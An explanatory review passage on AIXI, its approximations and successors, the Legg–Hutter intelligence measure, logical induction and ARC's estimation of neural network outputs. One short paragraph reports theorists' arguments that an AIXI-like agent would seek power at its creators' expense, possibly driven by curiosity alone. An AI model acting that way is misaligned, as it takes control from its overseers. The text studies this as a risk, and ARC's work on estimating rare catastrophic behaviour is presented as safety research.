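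Even this contrast is less clear if the ideal is Ebtekar and colleagues' version, whose programs can read the training data. A familiar pattern then has a short program that points to where the pattern occurs in the data, so both explanations predict few mistakes. A test that separates them would need patterns that are new to the network and come from programs that run quickly. Solomonoff's predictor ignores running time, but a network might fail on a slow program only because it ran out of steps.

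## What has AIXI contributed to learning agents?

Solomonoff's predictor does not affect the sequence it predicts, but an agent's actions change what it sees next and what it can ever find out. *Reinforcement learning*, the branch of machine learning that trains agents with numerical rewards, has many practical methods for handling this. AIXI defines the best possible agent for the same problem, given unlimited computation.

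### The equation

Suppose AIXI has taken actions $a_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}$ and received an observation $o$ and a reward $r$ after each. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write its next action, with a horizon of $m$ further steps, as

$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{o_t r_t}\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\sum_{o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}\big[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+m}\big]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_{t+m})\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_{t+m}r_{t+m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

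The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment. The universal computer $U$ runs it on a list of actions, and it prints observations and rewards. The last sum covers every program that fits the whole history so far and goes on to print one particular future.
- $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is that program's weight under the universal prior.
- The square bracket is the total reward in that future.
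- Each $\sum$ to the left of the bracket adds up the possible responses of the environment, and each $\max$ picks the best action given everything seen by then. They alternate because a later action can depend on an earlier observation.
- The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action itself, not its value.

The weights don't add up to 1, but dividing them all by the same number wouldn't change which action is best.

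An agent with two buttons illustrates the calculation. The blue button always gives a reward of 0.6. The red one gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the programs for these two cases are equally long. If only one press remains, the agent should choose blue, because red gives 0.5 on average. If two remain, it should start with red. Half the time it gets 1 and then another 1, and half the time it gets 0 and switches to blue for 0.6. The average total is 1.3, against 1.2 for pressing blue twice. AIXI therefore explores whenever it expects the information to increase its total reward, and it needs no separate rule for exploration. The choice also depends on the prior. If the program in which red always gives 0 is three bits shorter than the other, trying red is worthwhile only when more than 12 presses remain.

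### An approximation that could play small games

AIXI's sum over programs is uncomputable, and the number of futures it must consider grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 16 observations, eight steps give about 280 trillion futures, not counting rewards. Veness and colleagues replaced both the sum over programs and the search over futures with methods a computer could run.

They replaced the programs with context tree weighting, which Grau-Moya and colleagues later used as a benchmark for trained networks. Its models are trees that specify how many recent bits matter in each context, and every extra bit needed to describe a tree halves its weight. Within each context, a tree predicts the next bit from counts of earlier 0s and 1s. After three 1s and no 0s, it gives another 1 a probability of 3.5/4, or 87.5%. The number of trees grows roughly as $2^{2^D}$ with the maximum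 depth $D$, yet the algorithm computes the average over all of them in time proportional to $D$.

For the search they used Monte Carlo tree search, which samples futures instead of listing them:

1. Starting from the present, pick an action that did well in earlier simulations, with a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw an observation and a reward from the learned model.
3. Repeat until the simulation leaves familiar ground, then act at random up to the horizon.
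4. Add the total reward to the running average of every action along the way.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With unlimited simulations, the result converges to the exact calculation for the learned model.

The agent began each game without knowing its rules. The table shows what it needed for near-optimal play in five of the games.

| Game | Steps of experience | Simulations per move | Time per move |
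|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a small maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Tic-tac-toe against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s |
| Kuhn poker (three cards) | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s |

In the Tiger problem, one door hides a reward of 10 and the other a tiger that carries a penalty of 100. Listening carries a penalty of 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. Opening a door after listening once loses 6.5 on average. After two results that agree, the agent can be 97% sure, and opening the door gains about 6.7 on average. To do well, the agent must therefore accept the penalty for listening more than once before it opens a door.

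The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ possible states, in which the player could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill.

Veness and colleagues also replaced the tree search with a cruder planner that averaged the results of random futures after each possible first action. The score stayed the same or fell slightly on seven of eight games. Only a longer version of Tiger, in which the agent also had to stand up before opening a door, needed the deeper search. Most of the success on these games therefore came from the learned model.

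That model is also the main reason the agent didn't scale. The model used at most the last 96 bits, but a single 100-by-100-pixel black-and-white image has 10,000. Veness and colleagues wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound. They also had to give up AIXI's automatic exploration, which works only if the agent plans far ahead. Their agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so they made it act at random 90% to 99.99% of the time at first, and less often later.

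AIXI was a source of the algorithm here because it specified which two parts to combine, but the parts came from elsewhere. Context tree weighting is a 1995 method for predicting binary sequences, and the tree search, from 2006, had already worked well in programs that play Go.

### Agents that predict their own actions or returns

In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which replaces the search through future actions with a prediction of its own behaviour. It keeps one mixture over environments $\nu$ and another over *policies* $\pi$, which are rules for choosing actions. After each action, it gives more weight to the policies that had predicted that action. In the notation of Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, it then chooses

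$$a_t = \arg\max_a \sum_\pi \omega(\pi)\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,Q^\pi_\nu(a)$$

where $\omega$ and $w$ are the current weights and $Q^\pi_\nu(a)$ is the expected future reward from taking action $a$ now in environment $\nu$ and following policy $\pi$ afterwards. Only one maximisation remains. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following.

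This works only if the agent predicts its own actions well. Suppose the agent with two buttons has two presses left and expects to choose the second at random. Information has little value to the agent because it doesn't expect to use it, so starting with red is worth 1.05 and starting with blue is worth 1.15. The agent therefore presses blue, whereas AIXI would press red.

Catt and colleagues argued that Self-AIXI's performance converges to AIXI's. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, call some of the assumptions behind that proof unjustified. They repair the proof by making the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, and prove that this agent gets close to the best possible performance. No machine can run Self-AIXI, because it averages over every program, and Kim and Lee's experiments don't include an approximation of it.

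They did run a version of their own agent, AIQI, which has no model of the environment. For each available action, AIQI predicts the *return*, which is the total reward over the next $H$ steps, with later rewards counting for less. It takes the action with the highest expected return, apart from occasional random actions. An action's return is not known until $H$ steps later, so AIQI rotates among several predictors. With $H = 4$ and four predictors, the one used at step 13 has learned from the returns of steps 1, 5 and 9, and the return of step 9 depends only on rewards up to step 12.

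Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best achievable. For a margin of 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1 and each step's reward counting 90% as much as the previous step's, their formulas require one random action in 1,000, a horizon of 66 steps, 1,000 distinguishable levels of return and 104 predictors. They don't give a limit on how long the agent takes to reach the margin.

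The proof requires AIQI's mixture to include the correct predictor of AIQI's returns, a condition called a *grain of truth*. The condition is circular because those returns depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture. Theorists satisfy it with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

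AIQI can also go wrong when it learns from someone else's behaviour. Suppose a safe first move gives a reward of 0.2, and a risky one gives a reward of 1 if the player gets every later move right and 0 otherwise. A clumsy demonstrator gets the later moves right 10% of the time. AIQI learns that the risky move is worth 0.1 and avoids it, even though it could make the later moves correctly. AIXI would learn the rules from the same record and work out the winning sequence.

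In their experiments, Kim and Lee used context tree weighting to predict returns, and compared AIQI with the 2011 agent on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and a 4-by-4 grid. These were the same small games used to test the first approximation fifteen years earlier. AIQI earned more reward in the same computing time because it doesn't search. The older agent can still reach optimal play with far more computation, but Kim and Lee cut its simulations to 40 per move on the grid to keep the running time manageable.

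### Did deep reinforcement learning come from AIXI?

Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks with rewards, grew out of older methods rather than AIXI. Kim and Lee trace the dominant approach to work such as Christopher Watkins's Q-learning of 1989, which learns the value of actions directly from experience. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go back further, to Edward Thorndike's experiments on reward and punishment in animals in the 1890s. When DeepMind's researchers introduced their Atari-playing network in 2013, they described its training method as a variant of Q-learning.

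Some of the same people worked on both AIXI and learning agents. David Silver, who co-wrote the 2011 paper on approximating AIXI, later led the work on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Shane Legg, who developed a measure of intelligence with Hutter, co-founded DeepMind. Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which concedes that arguably "modern AI developments are not mainly driven by Universal AI theory".

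AIQI, which works without a model of its environment, brought the theory closer to existing practice. Practitioners had used model-free methods for decades, but until 2026 every established optimal agent in this theory used a model. Wyeth and Hutter make a similar point about rewards in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). AIXI maximises rewards because reinforcement learning looked promising when Hutter defined it, but leading AI systems are now trained mainly by next-token prediction, with reinforcement learning in a lesser role. They therefore extend AIXI to goals other than reward.

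### Agents trained on many tasks

AIXI could still help to explain agents whose developers never used it. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Vladimir Mikulik and colleagues trained networks with a memory on many tasks with known optimal strategies. Some were prediction tasks, and others were simple gambling tasks in which the player must find out which of several slot machines pays best. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal strategy. The researchers could also translate the networks' internal states into the optimal algorithm's closely enough for one to imitate the other.

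This result supports the Bayesian part of AIXI, but not its universal prior. The networks were near-optimal for the mix of tasks they were trained on, for the same reason that a predictor trained on many sequences learns to average over them. Grau-Moya and colleagues later found a close match on a richer family of sources, though their networks only had to predict, not act.

Genewein and colleagues extend the argument to language models. Self-AIXI and AIQI show that an ideal agent can in principle rely mostly on prediction, and training on internet text might produce an increasingly universal predictor. Following AIXI, one would then add explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues call these arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and leave open how far reinforcement learning teaches models to plan implicitly. AIQI's failure with the clumsy demonstrator is one reason for caution, because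 an agent that relies on accurate predictions of how well other people's choices turned out may make the wrong choice itself.

Theorists also use AIXI to reason about how very capable agents would behave. Wyeth and Hutter write that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that curiosity alone could lead to this behaviour. Their version of Self-AIXI can include a penalty for differing from the optimal policy, but a real agent could calculate this penalty only if it already knew that policy. They report no experiments.

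### Measuring intelligence

In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter called AIXI the gold standard at which practical general-purpose AI programs should aim. He and Legg had turned this into a score in 2007. The Legg–Hutter measure of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^\pi_\mu$$

where $V^\pi_\mu$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The sum runs over all computable environments. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, since it maximises the same weighted average. It needn't win at any particular task, and Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised method may beat it on a given set of benchmarks.

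Their report uses the measure to argue that intelligence is a continuum that extends far beyond humans, with AIXI at the end, though they say they don't mean it literally. They place systems on the continuum by comparing them with people. Human-level AI matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. In practice they rely on these comparisons because nobody can compute the score. Even an estimate would be a poor guide to any one useful skill, since a task that takes 1,000 bits to describe counts $2^{990}$ times less than one that takes 10.

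### When the prior is bad

The score also depends on the choice of universal computer, which matters more for agents than for predictors. A bad prior adds a limited number of bits to the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, because the data keep arriving whatever it predicts. An agent with a bad prior may never collect the data that would correct it.

Suppose the agent with two buttons is 90% sure that pressing red ends all rewards forever, and assigns 10% probability to the truth, that red gives a reward of 1 every time. Over $m$ presses, it expects $0.1m$ from red and $0.6m$ from blue, so it never presses red, however long its horizon. Both hypotheses predict the same rewards from blue, so pressing blue never changes these probabilities.

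Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, for as long as AIXI expects more than some tiny amount of reward from it. The prior is based on a universal computer chosen so that short programs describe worlds where any departure from the policy leads to zero reward for ever. They also proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum on the Legg–Hutter measure if the measure uses a different computer, and that any computable policy can score close to the maximum on some computer. They concluded that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of computer, though it might still serve as a gold standard.

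Genewein and colleagues reply that theorists often regard the choice of computer as irrelevant in the limit, though Genewein and colleagues accept that it may matter in practice. They suggest training on as much data as possible from interesting sources. This would help in the example, because one record of somebody pressing red and getting a reward of 1 would refute the agent's belief that red is deadly. It can't help against every prior, because on some computers "red becomes deadly tomorrow" is also a short program.

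Random exploration is a more direct remedy. Tor Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic agent, AIXI included, eventually gets close to the best achievable reward in every computable environment. AIQI does get close, given its grain of truth, because it keeps trying every action, and this holds whatever the exact weights in its prior. But if red really is deadly, AIQI will eventually press it and lose all future reward. It still counts as optimal under the theorem, because no action can earn a reward after that. An agent that doesn't know whether a trap exists can't test every action it fears without risking a trap, so the risks it takes have to depend on its prior.

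### An agent inside its environment

AIXI's equation has no term for computation time. Suppose pressing a button reduces reward by 0.1 but adds 1 if the $10^{100}$th decimal digit of π is even. A person would give the digit a 50% chance of being even and expect a net reward of 0.4 from pressing. Once AIXI's history is enough to identify the program that controls the button, AIXI presses it only if the digit is even. It would never give up reward for a faster computer to work out the digit, because the equation already uses every program's output.

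AIXI also stands outside the worlds it considers. Those worlds are computable and AIXI isn't, so none of them can contain AIXI or another agent like it. Meulemans and colleagues remove this separation by having the agent predict its own actions and observations as parts of a single "universe". Self-AIXI also predicts its own actions, but keeps separate beliefs about itself and the environment.

Treating an agent as part of its environment changes what it does when it meets a copy of itself. Suppose each copy gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will defect, because defecting scores higher in either case. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about its copy's, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a universal prior favours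 this kind of reasoning, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

Their agent's only uncertainty about itself is which program it is, and it learns this from its own behaviour. To include other universal agents among its hypotheses, it relies on a reflective oracle, which immediately answers questions about a computation, however long the computation would take. The agent therefore still has no way to represent uncertainty that comes from lacking the time to compute something, such as a distant digit of π.

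Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, start instead from limited computing. Their agent is a finite machine that, however large, runs inside a larger computation. One such world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which each cell's next state depends on its eight neighbours, and in which one can build a working computer. The agent's goal, called *interactivity*, rewards behaviour that is complex but still predictable from the agent's past experience. They show that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it ever stops learning. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while simpler linear ones sustained more of it as they grew.

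Unlike AIXI, this agent can fail to predict something only because it is too small to do the calculation. The practical version of interactivity counts prediction errors without distinguishing those caused by a missing fact from those caused by too little computing time. The agent has no separate probability for the result of a calculation it hasn't finished. Logical induction does supply such probabilities, and Genewein and colleagues name it among the alternatives that AIXI's limitations have prompted.

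## Which machine learning work draws on logical induction?

Few works draw on logical induction. Longterm Wiki's *Logical Inductors*, an undated entry in a third-party research index, lists 39 citations of the 2016 paper and rates one of them as influential. The works that draw on it come mostly from AI safety, the theory of rational choice and forecasting theory, and lately from language model training. No training method or forecasting tool in wide use appears to derive from it. Some research that looks related does not draw on it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures incoherence in language models' forecasts with a method based on Bruno de Finetti's work from the 1930s, and computer scientists independently developed a theory of calibration for observers with limited computing time.

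### The objection that it is exhaustive search

In the online discussion *Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, a critic who goes by Rob compares the algorithm to a robot author that generates every possible string of characters in an arbitrary order. Every efficient trader eventually joins the market, but on any given day only finitely many have joined.

If the algorithm stopped admitting traders after some number too large to write out, the theorems about all efficient traders would no longer hold, yet nobody alive would ever see a different price. Rob concludes that the guarantees depend on a part of the algorithm that makes no difference in practice. Similarly, a criterion that requires only eventual success doesn't distinguish between two ways of finding where a curve crosses zero. Newton's method follows the slope of the curve and usually gets close within a few steps, while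 trying every fraction in an arbitrary order eventually produces some that are as close as we like.

Vadim Kosoy, who had developed a similar theory for forecasting, replied that half of theoretical computer science consists of results about the long run. In Kosoy's view, the paper proves that certain goals are achievable at all, and efficient versions for particular kinds of problem may follow. Kosoy also pointed out that this kind of construction limits how much any one trader can win. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, where the pool gains at most a dollar and its members lose at most two, the *k*-th trader on the list, with a budget of *b* dollars, can win at most

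$$3 \times 2^{k+b} \text{ dollars}$$

That is $6,144 for the tenth trader with a one-dollar budget and nearly $10^{31}$ dollars for the hundredth. The order of the list therefore matters a lot, and Kosoy suggested putting traders with short programs first, as Solomonoff's prior does with hypotheses.

Another defender in the discussion argued that it is unreasonable to ask for a deadline by which every trader stops winning. A trader's program may contain the answer to some very hard question, and that trader will profit whenever the question comes up. One can therefore limit how much each trader wins, but not when. But the same defender agreed with much of the criticism and doubted that any practical algorithm would look much like a logical inductor, because finding stable prices is so hard.

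Rob allowed that a version with a well-chosen order might work, but said the order, rather than the criterion, would then explain its success. The defenders' bound supports this, since it is useful only for traders near the top of the list. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which Andrew Critch of the original team co-wrote, similarly concedes that the theory gives no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a task will need.

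### Training language models against small traders

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) replaces logical induction's endless list of traders with traders so small that a computer can check all their bets. It proposes that a language model understands a set of words to the extent that these traders can't make a guaranteed profit from the model's probabilities for related claims.

If a model gives a claim 70% and its denial 60%, for example, a trader can sell half a share of each and keep 15 cents whichever is true. Dragonevskiy calls the largest guaranteed profit per share traded the model's *exploitability*. The probabilities can all be made coherent without changing any of them by more than this amount, and no smaller limit would be enough.

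The traders fall into levels according to how many claims they may combine in one bet. At the lowest level they may combine two, such as a claim and its denial, or the same claim in two phrasings. At the next level they may combine three, for example "A is taller than B", "B is taller than C" and "A is taller than C". Traders at each level catch every inconsistency that those at lower levels catch, and usually more. For a fixed level, the time needed to check a set of probabilities grows only polynomially with the number of claims. Checking for full coherence is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also yield fast methods for a huge range of other problems for which none is known.

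Dragonevskiy infers that any system with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some rung. This doesn't quite follow, because some coherent probabilities are easy to compute. A system could treat every simple claim as false and work out from there whether claims built with "and", "or" and "not" are true. Its probabilities would be consistent, so no trader could exploit an inconsistency in them, but they would be uninformative.

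Another theorem in the paper concerns log loss, the usual training loss of language models. A model can minimise log loss perfectly and still give the same claim different probabilities depending on the style of the text before it. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of a training corpus. One always asserts a certain claim and writes formally 80% of the time. The other always denies it and writes formally 20% of the time. A model that minimises log loss perfectly will give the claim a probability of 80% after formal text and 20% after informal text. A trader can then buy a share in the claim for 20 cents after informal text, sell one for 80 cents after formal text, and keep 60 cents whether or not the claim is true. More data or a larger model won't help, because these are already the best possible predictions of the corpus.

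The model is right about the corpus, where style is evidence of who is writing. Dragonevskiy accepts this and attributes the problem to a mismatch between imitating authors and answering questions, since a user's choice of style isn't evidence about the claim. A logical inductor can't have this fault because it assigns each sentence a single probability at each time step.

Dragonevskiy tested three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3. He planned to abandon the project if the median exploitability was below 0.05 in every model, and it was, with a highest median of 0.024. Some inconsistencies were still large. Between a yes/no question in Russian and a true/false question in English, the guaranteed profit averaged 0.15 for the smallest model, equivalent to a gap of 30 percentage points between its two answers. The 7-billion model averaged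 0.064, more than the 3-billion model's 0.021. The larger model was almost perfectly consistent about capital cities, but its median profit on comparisons of mountains and rivers was 0.43 to 0.48.

The first training experiment used the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Some runs trained only on factual questions, and others also had a penalty equal to the best small trader's profit. The penalty cut the median profit on negations about a hundredfold, from 0.331 to 0.003. But two of the four runs collapsed and did no better than chance on a reasoning test. The collapsed models kept the traders' profit low either by giving every statement a probability of 50%, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth.

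A second experiment therefore added an *anchor*, a penalty for wrong probabilities on claims with known answers. The table gives averages over repeated runs.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from two phrasings (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | – | 84.8% |

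The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negations, but only the trader reduced the gap between phrasings. Eight of the ten runs with both the anchor and the trader were stable. Contrary to the ladder theory's prediction, the model also became more consistent on sets of three claims that the traders had never bet on. A replacement trader that had to learn which bets were sound produced similar consistency. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the profit on negations fell to zero, but one run in four collapsed.

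A later check weakens the case for treating low exploitability as a sign of understanding. For each type of bet, the untrained 7-billion-parameter model gave at least nine in ten of its answers a confidence of about 95% or more. Its near-zero median exploitability may therefore partly reflect uniform, unfounded confidence, since a model that is consistently wrong loses nothing to these traders.

All the claims came from templates about subjects such as cities, mountains and invented objects, so the experiments don't show that traders can improve a model's probabilities for unproved mathematics. They also leave out the part of logical induction that deals with time, because the traders are given the relations between claims at the start, whereas a logical inductor has to assign probabilities before its theorem prover has found those relations.

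### Testing promises instead of pricing sentences

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, apply the idea of logical induction to decisions. In each round, an agent chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives the actual reward. The agent has a list of hypotheses, each consisting of a recommended option and an estimate of its reward. They call the agent rational if it meets two conditions.

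- In the long run, its estimates are not above its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a sure reward of 0.6 and a reward equal to the next in a series of very distant binary digits of π, either 0 or 1. A hypothesis that recommends the sure option and predicts a reward of 0.6 is always right, so the agent can't reject it forever, and the agent's own estimate must rise to at least 0.6. The agent must then earn 0.6 on average, and if it can't predict the digits, it can do so only by taking the sure option nearly every time. If the sure reward is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and predicts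 a reward of 0.49 will earn more than that on average, and the agent will learn to choose the digit. AIXI would know each digit, while this agent learns the average reward from choosing the digits.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its savings. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. A hypothesis that promises 0.9 from the digits loses 0.4 on average each time it wins, and soon runs out of money. Small allowances let it try again, but less and less often. The auction doesn't need to search for stable prices, which is the most computationally demanding part of the logical induction algorithm. Its computing time only needs to grow slightly faster than the limit on the hypotheses' computing time.

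Oesterheld and colleagues explain that a logical inductor's probabilities aren't enough for choosing the action with the highest expected reward, because the agent also needs probabilities for what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take. In their example, the agent chooses between a sure reward of 0.5 and an option that gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure reward, and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows it will take the sure reward, it should switch, but if it knows it will switch, it shouldn't. The auction instead uses only rewards that the agent has received. Since the second option gives 0 whenever the agent takes it, the agent learns to take the sure reward.

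Under the theory, two such agents can learn to cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, but they can also settle close to any other pattern of play that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself alone. The agents consider only the current round's reward. The theory's guarantees hold only in the long run, so Rob's objection to logical induction applies here too. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the theory can help build better real systems.

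### Estimating a computation without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems safe, works on the same problem as logical induction with a different method. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts from mathematicians' habit of treating two facts as unrelated until they find a connection. For two quantities *X* and *Y* with no known connection, the best first guess for the average of their product is the product of their averages.

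One of their examples is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits. Does any 256-bit input produce all zeros? The answer is fixed, but nobody could try all $2^{256}$ inputs. If we treat the output bits as independent fair coin flips, each input has a chance of $2^{-256}$, and the probability that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - \left(1 - 2^{-256}\right)^{2^{256}} \approx 1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 63\%$$

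A *heuristic argument* is a chain of reasoning like this one, in which every step is valid except for the assumptions of independence. Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes any number of such arguments and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as not changing its guess in response to irrelevant arguments. They know of no algorithm that has all six.

The results can differ sharply from a logical inductor's. Assuming that *x* and *x* + 2 are prime independently gives about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes below *N*, so the twin prime conjecture gets a probability of 1. A logical inductor would never approach certainty about the conjecture if the axioms couldn't prove it. But the same reasoning implies infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, which is false because one number in every such pair is even. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that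 their probabilities don't include the chance of overlooking a connection like this, so it would be unwise to use them directly as betting odds.

ARC now applies this approach to neural networks. A network's weights determine its average output over a known distribution of inputs, so anyone who has the weights but not the average is logically uncertain about it. People usually estimate the average by running the network on random samples. For example, if an artificial neuron outputs its input when positive and 0 otherwise, and the input follows a standard bell curve, its average output is exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006.

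Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend such calculations to whole networks with random weights. Their method works out the averages, spreads and correlations of the neurons' outputs layer by layer, starting from the distribution of the inputs. For greater accuracy, it also tracks how far the distributions depart from bell curves. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

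The advantage is greater for rare events. Sampling a million inputs reveals almost nothing about an event with a probability of one in 100 million. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the new method sometimes estimates probabilities that small to within 30%, using about as much computation as a million samples. The center hopes eventually to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic, even if it never does so in testing.

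Researchers can compare estimators in this work by their error for a given amount of computation, a standard that logical induction lacks. So far the estimators have succeeded only on random networks, which do nothing useful. Training creates connections between neurons that the method would need as input, and the code often takes longer to run than sampling despite doing fewer operations. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains probability in terms close to logical induction's, as the best guess of a smart gambler with limited computing power. It also says the team doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding a network's structure and passing it to an estimator. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who came back in 2026 to lead the organisation, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes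 its researchers' work obsolete.

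## What do networks learn about functions they cannot compute?

A trained network performs a limited number of steps before it answers, so it can't work through a long calculation and has to rely on regularities it has learned to detect. Solomonoff induction and logical induction give different accounts of how an ideal reasoner would answer questions that require such a calculation. Number theory is a good subject for comparing these accounts with real networks, because its questions have definite answers that researchers can check.

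### Forecasts for the digits of π

If a 1,000-bit program generates the decimal digits of π, Solomonoff's predictor becomes nearly certain of each next digit after a few hundred. A rival hypothesis treats each digit as a random draw from ten equally likely possibilities. The π program starts up to 1,000 bits behind this rival, but the rival loses $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits per digit, so the π program catches up by about the 300th digit. Every further digit multiplies the odds in its favour by ten, which makes them about a billion to one by the 310th.

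A logical inductor has limited time each day. *Logical Induction* (2016) illustrates this in its abstract with an example that doesn't work if taken literally. Its example is that if late digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor gives a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large *n*. But on day *n*, traders may use any amount of time polynomial in *n*, and known methods find the *n*-th digit in fewer than $n^2$ steps once *n* is large. A trader could compute the digit, buy the true claim for 10 cents and later collect a dollar. To avoid exploitation, the market would have to learn these digits, so its prices for them would approach 0 or 1.

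The formal example in the body of the paper avoids this problem. On day *n*, Garrabrant and colleagues ask about the digit at position Ack(*n*, *n*), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows any tower of exponents of fixed height. In its standard form, it gives positions 3, 7 and 61 on the first three days. On the fourth, the position is

$$2^{2^{2^{65536}}} - 3$$

which has far too many digits to write out. The price of "this digit is a 7" tends to 10% for these positions, provided that no efficient method predicts them. Shortcuts like the formula that Plus Magazine describes, which gives a single binary digit of π without the earlier ones, don't threaten the example, because the work still grows with the position.

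The 10% figure rests on counting digits. Trueb (2016), in *Digit Statistics of the First π^e Trillion Decimal Digits of π*, found that strings of the same length, up to three digits, appear about equally often among the first 22.4 trillion digits. Computations have since reached 314 trillion digits, but according to *Can π generate itself?* (2026), nobody has proved that π is *normal*, meaning that every string of *k* digits appears with a long-run frequency of $10^{-k}$. Even a proof of normality would only establish how often strings appear across all of π's digits. The theorem also assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions where a digit's long-run frequency differs from 10%.

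Fan and Wang (2018), in *Learning from Pseudo-Randomness with an Artificial Neural Network*, labelled each digit of π high or low and trained a small network on 40,000 examples to predict the next label from the last six. It was right 50.12% of the time on 900,000 later digits, and a retrained network was right 50.03% of the time on nine million. Fan and Wang concluded that the networks had found a real pattern. But these results are only about 2.2 and 1.7 standard deviations above 50%, and a lasting advantage from six labels would mean that π isn't normal. The experiment also can't distinguish between the ideals. Six labels don't reveal where in π they came from, so any sensible predictor would give odds of about 50–50.

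### From a theorem about the limit to a finite network

The 10% result doesn't say by what day prices must be close to 10%, so no finite record of prices can contradict it. A trained network has a fixed size and no sequence of days, and it performs roughly the same number of operations for each symbol it outputs, whether the question is about the tenth digit of π or the $10^{100}$th.

A weaker expectation does carry over. A reasoner like a logical inductor should eventually use every regularity a fast method can find, and give sensible odds to whatever is left. To test this, we need questions for which we know how well a fast method could do.

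A logical inductor starts with axioms that define the function it is asked about, whereas the networks in these experiments receive only examples, each an input paired with its answer. The networks are therefore uncertain about which function they are learning as well as about its values. Solomonoff's predictor would also have to find the rule from the examples.

### Squarefree numbers from their remainders

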